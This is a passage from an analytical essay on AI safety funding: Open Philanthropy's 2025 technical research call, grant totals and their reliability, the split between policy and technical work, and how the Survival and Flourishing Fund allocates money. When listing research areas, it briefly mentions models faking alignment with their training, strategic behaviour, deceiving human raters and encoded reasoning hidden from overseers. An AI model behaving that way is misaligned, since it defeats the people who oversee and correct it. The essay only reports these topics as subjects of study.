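total good = *k* ln *F*, so the next dollar does *k*/*F* of good

The collapse more than halved the funding that Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive, which made the next dollar more than twice as valuable under this formula. This reasoning applies to all catastrophic risks, so it doesn't specifically support technical work. But it does show that Open Philanthropy already wanted to expand about a year before the 2025 call. Berger described the expansion in 2023 as "more about staffing than funding", since grants on catastrophic risks hadn't yet increased much.

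### What the 2025 call offered

In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $40 million to spend over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five groups. In the first group, one team tries to make a model behave safely while another tries to break it. The second covers sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to accept its training so that it can pursue other goals later. The third examines what happens inside models, and the fourth looks for theories that could predict a model's behaviour without anyone understanding it in full detail. The last covers other approaches, including clearer thinking about the risks and new research agendas.

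Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Strong applicants then wrote a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, with the upper figure five times the 2021 maximum. Grants could fund credits for commercial AI models, salaries for a single project, a new academic laboratory, general support for an existing institute or the founding of a new one. New institutes had to meet a higher standard. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for work on testing dangerous capabilities, with a deadline of 1 April.

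Staff also marked their favourite areas and those where proposals would face a high bar. Six of the eight favourites are in the groups on breaking safeguards and studying misbehaviour, where researchers can experiment on existing models. The three areas with a high bar were new, more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. Staffing therefore affected which technical work was likely to get money, as well as how much.

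### The reasons given in the call

AI progress was the most general reason. Open Philanthropy expected the record for the most capable AI system to be broken in 2025, possibly several times, without any spectacular breakthrough. It wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most of what knowledge workers do today within a few years. This is a reason to spend soon, but not to favour technical research over policy, because laws take time too.

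The risk of misalignment supports technical work in particular. A misaligned system pursues goals that nobody gave it and may harm people in the process. Open Philanthropy found the reasons to expect such goals "plausible (but not conclusive)". It noted that real models had already shown strategic behaviour and that developers hadn't managed to make their models reliably follow safety specifications the developers themselves had set.

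Open Philanthropy was worried about two stages of AI development. In the first, businesses, governments and armed forces give important work to AI agents of roughly human ability. In the second, AI systems far exceed human ability, and many of today's safety methods stop working because they depend on people being able to tell what the AI is doing. For example, developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater can't penalise a deception they don't notice. A law can forbid a company from releasing an unsafe system, but researchers still have to work out how to build a safe one.

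The call fits the nearer worry better than the later one. Open Philanthropy thought that making superhuman systems safe would require fundamental research towards a theory of how AI systems behave. Yet it starred only one area in its first-principles group and set a high bar for new agendas aimed at superintelligence. Perhaps it expected most such proposals to be weak, or had few people who could identify the good ones.

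The third reason was that newcomers could contribute. Open Philanthropy had seen many researchers move into safety from other fields and do useful work, so it encouraged applications even from people who had barely thought about the listed topics. If this is right, money and an easy first step can increase the number of good projects by drawing in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. That is a good reason to hold an open call instead of only renewing grants to familiar groups.

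Open Philanthropy didn't know how many researchers wanted funding, and called the request "partly an experiment" to gauge demand. It invited applications even from researchers who weren't sure they would accept a grant. This suggests that a shortage of staff wasn't the whole problem, because a team that only lacked time to approve excellent proposals wouldn't have needed to test whether people wanted the money.

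None of these reasons involves a lower opinion of policy work. In the call, Open Philanthropy directed applicants to its AI governance call if their projects didn't fit the technical one.

### The admission of March 2025

A month after the launch, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explained that Open Philanthropy was "now playing catchup" on technical AI safety. Berger thought the rate of spending had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical work earlier. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Its technical team had spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, so probably around half the total went to measuring what AI can do.

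He gave two main causes, one of which was that qualified senior people were hard to hire. Cotra had decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked outside the organization for a senior replacement with extensive technical safety experience but didn't find one, and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024. Open Philanthropy launched the call within a few months.

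The other cause was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger believed that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to notice how AI progress was changing what such grants were likely to achieve. People worried about deceptive AI once had to reason about systems that didn't exist. Signs of the predicted behaviour had since begun to appear in language models, so researchers could increasingly test predictions on real systems and see whether remedies helped.

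Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave much the same account a year later. Better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so the main obstacle had shifted from a lack of useful research approaches to a lack of money and talent.

The admission of disappointment is more persuasive than the complaints about hiring. Open Philanthropy was recruiting when it published both annual reviews, so it was convenient to say it was understaffed. It had no such reason to say that it had misjudged the value of its own field of research. But Berger didn't identify the grants that had disappointed him, so it's hard for an outsider to tell whether the research was poor or the expectations were too high.

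The same review was pessimistic about policy. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before deployment. The US Senate's 2023 forums on AI had produced little, and a better organised lobby now opposed AI safety regulation. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped provoke the backlash. In a single sentence, he called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing" and technical research "increasingly fruitful", which is the best evidence that favour shifted from policy to technical research.

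### What the call led to

Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for people it had asked to revise and resubmit. Other late applicants had to meet a high standard and faced slow replies, since most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

Coefficient Giving made over 200 technical safety grants worth $157 million in 2025, more than three times the $46 million it gave in 2024. Its chief executive partly credited the call for the increase. These figures cover all of the technical team's grants, and the letter doesn't give a separate total for the call. If it had spent exactly $40 million on the call and kept everything else at its 2024 level, the total would have been $86 million. The other $71 million must have come from spending more than planned on the call, growth in other technical grants, or both. Either way, Open Philanthropy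 found far more work it wanted to fund than the original budget allowed.

It is hard to trace the money any further. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among the principal supporters behind more than $30 million of commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, received in 2025. It is unclear whether any of that money came through the call.

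Open Philanthropy also changed its approval procedure for the call so the team could move faster, and other teams later considered something similar. So the team may have expanded its output partly by spending less time on each decision, which can raise grants per grantmaker in the identity above without adding grantmakers.

The team expected to issue more calls. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers from MATS, a research training programme, lists "future RFPs" among the things they would help to shape. They might also investigate grants and find ways to start new organisations. A member of the technical team similarly writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the job does not consist of sorting through a pile of proposals.

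By the late summer of 2026, very large grants had become much more prominent. Coefficient Giving had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which was slightly more than all its technical giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving had also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious new safety projects. An initial $10 million went to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved that grant 12 days after first speaking with him, going considerably further in backing newcomers than they had in the 2025 call.

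Large grants suit a funder that is short of people, since staff can direct as much money with one investigation as with hundreds of small ones, but each mistake costs more. Coefficient Giving still described itself as constrained by staff time despite the faster decisions and the new hires, so it can't have launched the 2025 call because that limit had disappeared entirely.

### A change of mind, or more staff?

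A loss of faith in policy work would not be enough to explain the call if Open Philanthropy's technical and policy teams both fund whatever meets a shared standard. It would lead to fewer policy grants but no new technical ones. Money would move from policy to technical work only if the total were fixed, and Open Philanthropy had told applicants that it could spend substantially more than $40 million. Still, Berger's contrast between the two and the timing of the call, after a year of political defeats, are consistent with a loss of faith in policy.

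It also kept funding policy work. Later in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen praised proposals for legislation in the same essay that referred readers to the technical call. The governance call stayed open until 25 January 2026. In a closing notice copied by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, Coefficient Giving said it expected its AI governance giving to keep growing that year and was ending the open call to give its staff more time to look for projects themselves. Political setbacks don't necessarily make policy grants less valuable, because advocates facing organised opponents may need more help.

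The other interpretation is that Open Philanthropy had long wanted to spend more on technical work and finally had the staff to do it. Cotra's recruiting in 2023, Berger's plan to double spending on catastrophic risks, and the short gap between Favaloro's appointment and the call all support this. But technical giving had already roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, from about $25 million to about $50 million, if the two estimates count the same things. Cotra had thought more staff could readily bring an increase of that size, though she had said it might go higher. Berger still called the increase too slow, and by 2025 the total was more than six times the 2022 figure. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have become more ambitious over that period.

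The formula for the next dollar helps to separate these explanations. A funder that spends until the next dollar only just clears its bar will stop when *k*/*F* equals the bar. In a field with no other donors, it would therefore spend:

*F* = *k* ÷ bar

A shortage of staff keeps spending below this target level, and hiring lets it catch up. A higher opinion of technical research raises *k* and therefore the target itself. Berger's two causes correspond to these effects. The causes probably aren't independent, since an organisation that expects little from technical research has less reason to work hard to fill a senior technical job.

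The staffing explanation best explains the slow spending before 2025 and the timing of the call. The size of the increase and the preference for experiments on existing models make more sense if Open Philanthropy had also changed its mind about technical research. Neither explanation requires Open Philanthropy to have lost faith in policy. The defeats of 2024 may still have made it easier to argue internally for technical work, and a fall in Coefficient Giving's policy grants after the call would suggest that those defeats mattered more.

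## Do Coefficient Giving's grants match its reasons?

As far as an outsider can tell, Coefficient Giving's grants only partly match its reasons. Technical grants rose steeply after Open Philanthropy rebuilt its technical team, which fits the staffing explanation. Early policy money seems to have gone mostly to research and institutions, which fits the uncertainty argument, though it might have gone there for other reasons too. It is unclear whether policy's share of AI giving rose after 2023, because the published figures for policy are much worse than those for technical work.

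### The yearly figures

Two sources give useful annual figures. Coefficient Giving's staff have given totals or estimates for technical grants since 2022. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* provides an outside count. Its author downloaded the grants database in 2024, kept everything under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and separated policy grants from the rest. The author then sorted the non-policy grants by research area, usually from their titles alone, and warned that the results contain errors.

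| Year | Technical grants, according to staff | Non-policy AI grants without evaluations, outside count | Wider totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25M | $62.1M | – |
| 2023 | about $25M by October | $43.4M | – |
| 2024 | $46M | $10.8M (projected) | – |
| 2025 | $157M | – | $351M committed; about $400M in public grants |
| 2026 | at least $240M by late summer | – | over $1bn expected |

The 2026 technical figure includes only the commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The $351 million and $1 billion totals cover technical safety, security and field-building. The $400 million figure is an estimate from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for funders and people seeking funding. The *Bulletin* counted 226 public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds in 2025.

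The table starts in 2022 because the available totals for earlier years combine technical, policy and capacity grants. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* analysed those combined totals and found that they rose by an average of about $9 million a year. The increase was uneven, and a straight line explained only 40% of the variation between years. Extending the line to 2025 predicted $105 million, roughly a quarter of the total in public grants that the *Bulletin* later counted. Total AI giving clearly sped up, but that doesn't show which kind of work benefited most.

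In the technical columns, staff's figures nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the outside count fell by 83%. Much of the gap comes from evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. Evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million in non-policy grants in the outside count for 2024.

The outside count also treats everything that isn't policy as technical, including field-building. That may be why its 2022 figure is more than twice Cotra's estimate. Some of the later fall could reflect a change in how grants were labelled. For example, Open Philanthropy listed a grant of £845,790 to ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment work, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search for AI grants alone would miss it.

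Staff figures suggest a much smaller fall in research other than evaluations. If the technical team spent all of its roughly $25 million for AI agent benchmarks in 2024, about $21 million of that year's $46 million in technical grants went to other work. Even if all $25 million of technical grants in 2022 had gone to other work, that work would have lost only $4 million, or 16%, though its share of technical grants would have fallen from 100% to 46%. So the critics of 2024 were right that evaluations had taken over much of the technical budget, but the 80% fall in other research seems to result largely from how the outside count sorted the grants.

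### What 41 grants show

To compare technical work with policy, we have to look at individual grants. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists 25, apparently from around the start of 2025. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* puts 20 grants from June 2025 at the top of its list, 16 of them relevant to AI safety. Sorting these 41 grants by purpose gives the following amounts, with capacity building left out of the shares:

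| Grants | Technical | Policy | Mixed | Capacity | Technical share if mixed counts as technical | Technical share if mixed counts as policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.4M | $13.2M | $7.7M | $1.7M | 50% | 20% |
| June 2025 | $17.6M | $11.1M | $0 | $27.3M | 61% | 61% |
| Both | $23.0M | $24.3M | $7.7M | $28.9M | 56% | 42% |

(One technical grant, to the University of Texas at Austin, has no listed amount.)

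The mixed money is $4.1 million in general support for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, and $3.6 million for research on AI trends and impacts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone else might reasonably sort a few of the smaller grants differently. For example, $660,000 to MATS, a training programme, counts as technical here because its stated purpose is research expenses.

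Technical and policy work received about the same amount across the 41 grants, and capacity building received more than either. There were 19 technical grants and 8 policy grants, but the policy grants averaged about $3 million and the technical ones about $1.3 million, so counting grants would make technical work look much more favoured than it was. The 41 grants total about $84 million, roughly a fifth of the public total for 2025, and they aren't a random sample, so we can't infer the split for the whole year from them.

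### How one grant can change the balance

The largest technical grant from June 2025 was $10.9 million to OpenMined for "secure enclaves", protected hardware that could let outsiders test a model without the developer handing it over. Excluding that grant lowers the technical share for June from 61% to 38%. Excluding instead the largest policy grant, $8.3 million to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises it to 86%. A single month's figures are therefore nearly useless as evidence of what Open Philanthropy preferred.

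A full year is steadier. Technical grants worth $157 million were about 39% of the $400 million in public grants for 2025. The largest grant on either list was $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Without it, the public total falls to about $374 million and the technical share rises to 42%. (Both percentages are probably too high, since the $157 million may include grants that Coefficient Giving never published.)

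Total giving was smaller in earlier years, so a single grant could distort the picture more easily. Open Philanthropy launched CSET, the research centre at Georgetown, in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. That is more than Cotra's estimates of technical giving for 2022 and most of 2023 combined. A chart based on award dates would put all $55 million in 2019 and show an apparent collapse in policy giving afterward. Spreading the grant over its five years adds $11 million a year through 2023 and removes some or all of that collapse. The number of governance grants peaked in 2020, but the CSET grant alone could easily have exceeded their combined value.

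RAND is harder to classify. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The AI part of the money counts as mixed because RAND gives policy advice but also produced the study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Technical grants totaled only about $25 million by October 2023, so moving RAND from one category to the other would noticeably change the year's balance.

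On the technical side, the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was larger than Cotra's estimate of the total for all technical grants in 2022. The $160 million for Resolution in 2026 is larger still, and is at most 16% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year.

Technical grants could also fall as a share of the total in 2026 while growing in dollars. In 2025 they made up 45% of the $351 million committed, or about $158 million. Known technical commitments for 2026 are already about 50% higher, at $240 million, but that is at most 24% of the expected $1 billion. More technical grants will presumably follow, so the final share should be higher. If it reached 35%, it would still be lower than in 2025, but technical work would receive more than twice as many dollars.

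### What the database leaves out

Coefficient Giving leaves a few grants unpublished for safety, privacy or political reasons, and it sometimes waits for a recipient to announce a grant before publishing it. It says only that it "may" publish contracts, including those that pay for research anyone can use. Such contracts serve much the same purpose as grants, so a total based on grants alone would understate its research spending.

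When grants are posted late, comparing a recent year with a complete earlier one is likely to show a decline that didn't happen. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) compiled the giving of several large funders and at first reported an overall decline. A commenter then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco raised the figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for late and unpublished grants, but warned that they were no longer comparable with earlier years.

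The outside count of technical grants probably has this problem too. Its $28 million comes to about $34 million when scaled up to a full year at the rate its author used for the projection. Coefficient Giving later put the 2024 technical total at $46 million, even though its definition seems narrower.

Some gaps in the public record may remain even after more grants are published. Coefficient Giving says it made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the *Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, found only 226 public grants of all kinds in the two funds. If the 41 grants above are typical, slightly under half of those 226, or roughly 105, would be technical. The other hundred or so technical grants may be unpublished or included in combined entries.

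Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* shows that one database entry, for $2,995,207, combines two grants. Longterm Wiki labels that entry "Global Catastrophic Risks", while Open Philanthropy's own list puts it under AI. Labels matter even more for the June 2025 grants, where BlueDot and two other training or advice groups are listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Searching only the AI heading would miss these three groups, which received 48% of the month's AI safety money.

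Copies of the database can be out of date too. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) is a searchable version covering several funders. In February 2026 a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages listed later ones. Foerster fixed the problem within days.

The last gap is the advice that staff give to other donors. In November 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team". The critic stood by the estimate for Open Philanthropy as a whole but accepted that the figure could be substantially lower for AI governance. Grants that other donors made on the policy team's advice may not appear in Open Philanthropy's database, and would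 not appear in Good Ventures' own. The published lists therefore probably understate policy giving more than technical giving. Neither side gave a figure for the policy team, so we can't correct for this.

### Did the early policy money avoid advocacy?

If Open Philanthropy chose its early grants because it was unsure which policies would help, the money should have gone to studying AI policy and building institutions, with little for campaigns. The grants it described in 2020 fit that pattern, and later grants continued it. After a first grant to the research organisation Rethink Priorities in July 2021, Open Philanthropy gave it $2,728,319 over two years to expand its work on AI governance.

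In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in the same series of *Quick takes* that most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He still gave uncertainty as the reason.

By then, some of the money was going to advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Responsible Innovation $3 million over two years for general support, describing its work as "AI-related issue promotion" as well as research and education. Two of the eight policy grants in the 2025 sample have "advocacy" in their titles: $2.3 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy. Together they are 12% of the policy money in the sample, and general support may have paid for more advocacy. The move from almost pure research towards some advocacy is what we'd expect from a funder whose doubts had eased a little, or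 who thought time was running out.

Still, this prediction could have held even if Coefficient Giving had other reasons for its choices. A private foundation worried about lobbying rules would also favour research, as would a donor who disliked publicity. And if the withheld grants are mostly advocacy, the public list would lean towards research whatever the true balance. Checking that balance requires knowing how much unpublished policy money went to research and how much to advocacy, which Coefficient Giving could publish without naming recipients.

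The distinction itself is also unclear. CSET was a research centre, but one of its former staff helped to design export controls. Open Philanthropy paid the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 to publish papers on AI governance, hold roundtables and prepare policy briefings. The papers are research, but the briefings are meant to influence governments. A funder can affect which laws get passed without committing itself to a particular one. The uncertainty argument therefore explains why Open Philanthropy stayed away from campaigns much better than it explains why it funded people so close to government.

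### Did policy grow after 2023?

Coefficient Giving's governance funding appears to have grown in dollars. When the funder closed its governance call, it expected this funding to keep growing.

GovAI's grants, for example, totaled $7.2 million over eight months. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists two general support grants worth $1 million together in November 2024, then $3 million in general support and $441,613 for field-building in February 2025. Good Ventures' list adds $2.8 million in June. But GovAI was one of Open Philanthropy's oldest policy grantees, and its funding could have come at the expense of others.

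The claim about share holds only if policy giving grew faster than technical giving. Staff's figures for technical grants rose by a factor of about 1.8 between 2022 and 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, technical grants rose by a factor of 3.4. Policy giving is unlikely to have grown that much in the same year, so it probably lost ground to technical work in 2025, even if policy received more money than ever.

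The policy total can't be reliably worked out by subtraction. Public grants for 2025 came to about $400 million, and the $351 million in commitments covered technical safety, security and field-building, which would leave about $49 million for policy. But the commitments may include unpublished grants, which the public total leaves out, and the two figures may define AI work differently. The eight policy grants in the sample already come to $24.3 million, which suggests that $49 million is too low, though it doesn't show by how much.

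The AI governance team's total for each year from 2022 to 2025, counted the same way as the technical team's $46 million and $157 million, would show whether the expansion raised policy's share relative to technical work. It did if policy giving in 2024 was more than about 1.8 times its 2022 level. If it was less, Open Philanthropy expanded policy giving in dollars while technical giving grew faster, and "expansion" would be a slightly misleading word for the change in the split.

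### Did technical grants rise once the team grew?

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled in 2025. Its giving across all causes grew by just over 50% that year, so technical AI safety's share of its total giving roughly doubled.

The kind of research funded changed more slowly than the amount of funding. About 92% of the technical money in the June 2025 grants went to testing AI systems: the OpenMined enclaves, a $3.4 million Berkeley benchmark for offensive hacking and a $1.9 million Stanford project to make benchmarks more reliable. Grants to study the kinds of misbehaviour that the 2025 call emphasised were much smaller. For example, the University of Maryland received $218,000 to study "encoded reasoning", in which a model's written reasoning carries a meaning that people can't read.

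June may have been too early to judge, because the call was still open for revised applications and the separate call for capability tests had closed first. Grants from the second half of 2025 would be better evidence. If most of them also paid for tests, it would be hard to argue that the 2025 expansion corrected the balance critics complained about in 2024.

Even a clear rise in technical funding wouldn't prove that staffing alone had limited it, because by 2025 researchers also had better models to experiment on and the team had a faster approval process. To separate these causes, we'd need the number of technical grantmakers and the number of grants for each year. If grants per person stayed the same while the team grew, staffing was the main constraint. If grants per person rose sharply, better projects or faster decisions must explain much of the increase.

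### The critics, and what staff have answered

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* makes the best-documented complaint. It divides technical grants into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer now, and "investment", such as training and forecasting, whose benefits come later. Most of the money went to investment, and very few grants aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe to build. The author worried that the heavily funded evaluations would show when frightening systems had arrived, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them or make anyone act on the results.

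The value of an evaluation grant depends mainly on whether evidence of danger leads to action. A benchmark for hacking ability doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it could do a lot of good if a government required companies to run it and delay the release of models that did badly. In that case, a policy grant would make an evaluation grant more valuable. Open Philanthropy was paying for both, so the author's complaint applies most strongly if the policy work fails. That was a realistic possibility, because by Berger's own account policy progress in 2024 had been disappointing.

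A related criticism was that Open Philanthropy described AI safety as a priority and paid to recruit people into it, but funded little of the technical work they had trained for. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

His two explanations conflict somewhat, because if a team can't find enough excellent projects, making it larger wouldn't help much. They are compatible if finding and developing projects is the slow part, so that a small team sees only the few that arrive complete. The next year's results support that explanation. The more than 200 technical grants in 2025 suggest that many researchers had worthwhile ideas but hadn't turned them into proposals until someone asked. However, the totals alone can't rule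 out that the team lowered its standard in 2025.

Advocates had the opposite complaint, that too much policy money went to research. They accepted that advocacy is more likely to backfire, but argued that a funder who expects transformative AI within five years must eventually take that risk. This is a fair challenge to the 2020 reasoning. Muehlhauser answered in *Quick takes* that most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks, such as company safety policies and chip export controls, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. But he also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risks. If he is right about that barrier, public advocacy deserves a substantial budget, and the few advocacy grants in the public lists look small.

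Political limits on the money may explain part of the shortfall. Muehlhauser acknowledged in the same discussion that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this mattered little in practice because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and his team had found few good enough projects despite searching for years. The critic replied that the team wasn't in contact with most of the people who could do good work, partly because of Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' own choices. People may also decide against starting a conservative AI policy group if they think the largest funder won't support it.

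A list of grants can't settle that argument, because it leaves out rejected applications and groups that were never founded. It would help to know how many right-of-centre proposals the team received, how many it recommended and how many found a donor. If there were only a few proposals and most found funding, that would support Muehlhauser's claim that there was enough money, but it wouldn't explain why there were so few proposals.

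## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose, and what does Jaan Tallinn say he wants?

Coefficient Giving has separate teams for technical and policy work, so its leaders can debate which should grow. SFF has a single pool of applicants and a panel of Recommenders, and a calculation determines how its money is split between the two kinds of work. Tallinn has published his priorities for AI, but he leaves much of the choice to other people, so his aims explain SFF's grants only as far as they influence the calculation.

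### From application to grant

SFF accepts applications all year through a single form. Applicants use the same form to request a "speculation grant", a quick award that usually arrives within a month of approval. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses individual "speculators", who have their own budgets and approve these grants by weighing SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement.

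A speculation grant also guarantees a place in the next funding round. Without one, an applicant gets in only if a Recommender adds the application by hand, which rarely happens. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That percentage excludes applications that were never evaluated, so Speculators could still be rejecting most requests. A Speculator's budget can grow through later adjustments that the fund calls "impact futures". The name suggests a reward for backing projects that turn out well. If so, Speculators have a reason to guess what Recommenders will like, and their choices probably reinforce the Recommenders' tastes.

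The round takes six to eight months. Recommenders judge each application by what it would do for long-term survival and flourishing, as the funders understand those goals. They estimate how much good the applicant's first dollar would do and the most money the applicant could use. These estimates produce a curve in which each additional dollar does less good as the grant gets larger. Recommenders then discuss their estimates, vote on which applications to talk about, and revise their numbers until the last meeting.

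Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. In the version described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then takes the Recommenders in turn and uses their curves to allocate each portion of money. Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end and also make grants that the process didn't support. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the Recommenders' numbers later justified only $223,000.

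SFF deducts any speculation grant from the final award but never asks for money back, so an applicant receives the larger of the two:

total received = max(speculation grant, recommendation)

If the Recommenders support $100,000 for a group that already has $20,000 from Speculators, the group gets another $80,000. If it already has $150,000, it keeps that and gets nothing more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts the excess over what Recommenders supported at $0.85 million, about 4% of the round. Speculators therefore influence which groups get considered much more than they influence the final amounts.

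SFF's rules also affect which kinds of work can get funding. Independent researchers need a charity to receive the money for them, while companies can apply directly and may get an investment instead of a grant. Funding for lobbying seems possible too. In 2023, Tallinn's money for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, went through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process and builds its software. As at Coefficient Giving, the law seems to affect mainly how the money reaches recipients.

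### How $300,000 divides itself

A small invented example shows how this produces a split. Suppose that two applicants, a technical laboratory and a policy think tank, are competing for $300,000, which SFF will give out in steps of $100,000. There are two Recommenders. Ada believes mostly in technical research and Ben mostly in policy. They give these values to each successive $100,000:

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
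|---|---|---|---|
| Ada on the laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ada on the think tank | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on the laboratory | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben on the think tank | 9 | 7 | 6 |

If Ada controlled all the money, she would give the whole $300,000 to the laboratory, because she values even its third $100,000 more than the think tank's first. Ben would give it all to the think tank.

The funder has to decide how far to trust each of them. Say he values Ada's first choice at 10 and her second at 8, and Ben's first at 9 and his second at 6. The three highest values are 10, 9 and 8, so Ada chooses first, then Ben, then Ada again:

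1. Ada gives $100,000 to the laboratory (10 against 4).
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the think tank. It is worth 9 to him, while the laboratory, which already has Ada's money, has dropped to 4.
3. Ada gives another $100,000 to the laboratory (8 against 3).

The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the think tank with $100,000, so two-thirds of the money goes to technical work. Neither Recommender wanted that split, and the funder never stated a view on technical work or policy.

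But his opinion of the Recommenders mattered a great deal. Suppose he now values Ada's second choice at 6 and Ben's at 8. Ben then gets the last turn and gives it to the think tank (7 against 4), which reverses the split even though no one has changed their mind about either applicant. An outsider looking only at the grants would see technical money fall by half and might conclude that the funder had lost faith in technical research.

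(SFF's real calculation has many more Recommenders and applicants, and it needn't move in such large steps. Larger steps exaggerate how much a single turn matters.)

### One enthusiast is enough

Taking turns also protects unpopular projects. We can add a campaign group to the example that can use only $100,000. Ada rates it at 11 and Ben at 0. If Ada has two turns and Ben has one, she now funds the campaign group first and the laboratory second, while Ben funds the think tank. Each organization gets $100,000.

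Averaging the two Recommenders' numbers instead would leave the campaign group with nothing. Its average is 5.5, which is lower than the averages for the laboratory's first $100,000 (7.5), the think tank's first $100,000 (6.5) and the laboratory's second $100,000 (6).

SFF says in its announcements that its process is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them like. Since 2024 it has also used some averaging, through a simulated evaluator called the "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that gives every real Recommender's numbers equal weight. It accounted for about 9% of the money recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

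The preference for enthusiasm matters for policy because a policy grant may do harm, which worried Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy. If Ben rated the campaign group at zero because he thought it would backfire, his rating would have no effect on Ada's turn in the basic calculation. He could try to persuade her during the discussions, or publicly disown the grant afterwards, which SFF marks with an asterisk beside the recipient's name. Tallinn could also cut the grant at the end. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator has traditionally had to convince senior colleagues, so we would expect SFF to fund more advocacy than Coefficient Giving does, even if the evaluators at both had the same opinions.

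### The people whose numbers count

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its Recommenders independent assessors whose membership changes regularly. The smaller panels, which have three members each, changed only partially between 2024 and 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were Recommenders for the Freedom Track in both years, and Irene Solaiman served on the Fairness Track in both.

Some Recommenders have also known Tallinn for a long time. Nathan Labenz, a Main Track Recommender in 2025, interviewed him at Effective Altruism Global (2018) and said they had first met eight years earlier. "Independent" here seems to mean that Recommenders are free to decide, so Labenz can still disagree with Tallinn. But a donor who draws on people he knows will probably get evaluators who share some of his assumptions.

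Recommenders' ties to applicants also matter. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two other Main Track Recommenders in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their conflict of interest, rather than a low opinion of the institute's work, may partly explain why the Main Track recommended much less for it than the Freedom Track did.

The second half of 2023 offers a rare chance to see the funder's own influence, because Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he helped to found, used the same Recommenders. The institute gave about $1.5 million to only four groups, at least three of which work on policy, while Tallinn funded dozens of recipients, including many technical ones. Both funders had the same applicants and evaluators, so the difference presumably came from how they weighted the Recommenders and from their final adjustments. It somewhat exaggerates their disagreement,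 since a grant from one funder lowers the value of the next dollar from the other to the same group.

### Letting other donors decide some of it

In 2025 SFF added matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. To claim a $100,000 pledge, a group must raise $100,000 from other donors if SFF matches at 1x, $200,000 at 0.5x, and about $33,000 at 3x.

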